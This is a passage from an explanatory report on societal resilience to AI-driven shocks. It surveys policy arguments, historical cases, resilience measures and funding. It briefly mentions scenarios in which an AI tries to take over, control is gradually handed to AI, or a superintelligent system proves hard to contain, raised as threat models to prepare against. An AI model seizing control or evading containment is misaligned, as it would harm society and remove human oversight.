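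Only the first of these requires unrest. A society weakened in these ways might let a few people take extreme power, gradually hand control to AI systems, or fail to stop an AI that tried to take over. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely. He also deliberately leaves AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, out of the model to examine how things could go badly.

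The main question for both accounts is whether societies recover between shocks. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each shock removes 10 per cent of a society's current capacity to cope. If the society regains all of this before the next shock, it can go on indefinitely. If it regains only half of each loss, it has about 60 per cent of its original capacity after ten shocks and 36 per cent after twenty. AI could make matters worse by increasing the damage from each shock or by shortening the time between shocks.

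Societies have sometimes adapted after a shock and sometimes suffered lasting harm. British rest centres were far better in 1941 than in September 1940, and Estonia built better defences after 2007. But American trust in doctors has not recovered since 2020, and measles has returned as vaccination has fallen. Slow harm of this kind is the best evidence for the accumulative view, though it shows only that losses can last and spread, not that they end in collapse.

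Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual harm but think it is unlikely to be existential. They also point out that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about companies and governments increasing inequality and eroding trust by using AI in their own interests.

### The argument for resilience

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish changing what AI can do, or who can use it, from adapting society to AI that already exists. They argue that the first approach gets harder as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later one company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Adaptation can reduce harmful uses (avoidance), stop them from succeeding (defence) or limit the consequences (remedy). For a cyberattack, these could mean prosecuting attackers across borders,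 using AI to find weaknesses before they do, and rehearsing how to restart the power grid.

Some remedies carry risks in how officials react. For elections, Bernardi and colleagues suggest transparent investigations and, in extreme cases with strong evidence, a new vote. Romania's annulled 2024 election shows how much depends on the strength of that evidence.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and make resilience the main defence against catastrophic misuse. They argue that restricting access to powerful models would delay misuse by only months, because freely available models soon catch up, and that enforcing the restrictions would require increasingly intrusive powers. When worms spread through the early internet, defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws rather than rationing computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that schools,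 hospitals and power grids are in real danger from AI-assisted attacks now.

Kapoor and Narayanan restated this position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. In their view, existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They treat alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, as one defence among several, and call resilience the most neglected.

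The historical cases support part of the argument against restrictions. The public is usually an asset in an emergency, and services such as billeting, income relief and deposit insurance made a visible difference. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that defenders will keep up with attackers who use AI, and the cases cannot show that.

### What governments could measure and build

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and give examples of measures for each.

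| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Stronger log-ins and regular security checks | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Early warning for occupations at risk |
| Absorb | Isolating infected systems while backups run | Early detection and contact tracing | Unemployment insurance and training |
| Recover | Restoring data from offline copies | Stockpiles of vaccines and medicines | Retraining and redevelopment |
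| Adapt | Incentives for security and reporting of incidents | Stronger international rules | Lifelong learning |

Most of these measures address direct damage, so they are worth having whether or not the public would panic. But Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested", and have little evidence about how well most measures would work against AI. They list media literacy as a defence against fakes, but Ternovski and colleagues found that warnings about deepfakes made people doubt genuine videos. Defensive tools can also help attackers, who can use the same software to find weaknesses.

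*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how prepared a country is. It groups indicators under vulnerability (the conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (what it can use straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the danger over years). The indicators range from poverty and tax revenue to medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install security updates. The paper suggests counting users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, as a rough guide to the supply of cybersecurity skills.

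They tried the framework on Australia with public data and did not calculate an overall score. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard or comparable results from other countries. But they did find specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles and in the screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. For biological risks they relied partly on the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, shortly before Covid-19 killed more people per head in both than in many other rich countries.

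The framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks so far. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends it to AI agents and to what companies contribute. An index for job losses or fabricated media would need different indicators. History suggests some, such as how much income workers keep after a layoff, whether they can get other work, how many spare staff care homes have, and whether people believe official announcements. Nobody has shown that such an index would have predicted which societies coped.

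Governments have begun to pay for some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute's resilience programme studies how people use AI in practice and the financial instability that AI agents might cause, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). The institute has offered up to £4 million in grants. Bengio and colleagues also list $50 million from OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic and $2 million from a joint Microsoft and OpenAI fund. Together these come to less than $70 million, about 0.2 per cent of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that pledge covers.

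### When belief in resilience becomes complacency

Officials who expect panic withhold warnings, while those who expect resilience may provide too little support. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That wouldn't make the essay wrong, but readers may use it to justify doing too little.

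In many historical cases people reacted too little. Half of the South Londoners with a shelter nearby did not use it, and many people were slow to leave the World Trade Center. This is a reason to warn people earlier and more plainly, rather than to relax about the danger, since they are unlikely to panic and may well move too slowly.

Calm can also hide injury. The wartime Ministry of Pensions had a financial interest in believing that air raids did not cause neurosis. Similarly, a government that praised its citizens' resilience after mass layoffs could use that praise to justify cutting their benefits.

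Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a government might praise resilience without funding it, which would leave protection to luck. Resilience requires laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the president. They acknowledge that the American government's record on resilience is poor. Bengio and colleagues add that its benefits are spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to bear the cost.

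The danger is greatest where the harm is direct. After an engineered pandemic, good behaviour could slow the infection but could not undo the deaths, so delaying access to a dangerous model by even a few months might be very valuable if governments used the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such a delay could help defenders, but would rather put the effort into screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. The two approaches are compatible, and planners who are unsure which will fail have good reason to use both.

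AI threat models lead to different conclusions about whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and think three of them, including early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help however AI develops. The fourth includes open release, which could spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from controlling AI, but could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Whether that is wise depends on how capable and controllable future AI systems will be, which evidence about how crowds behave cannot settle.
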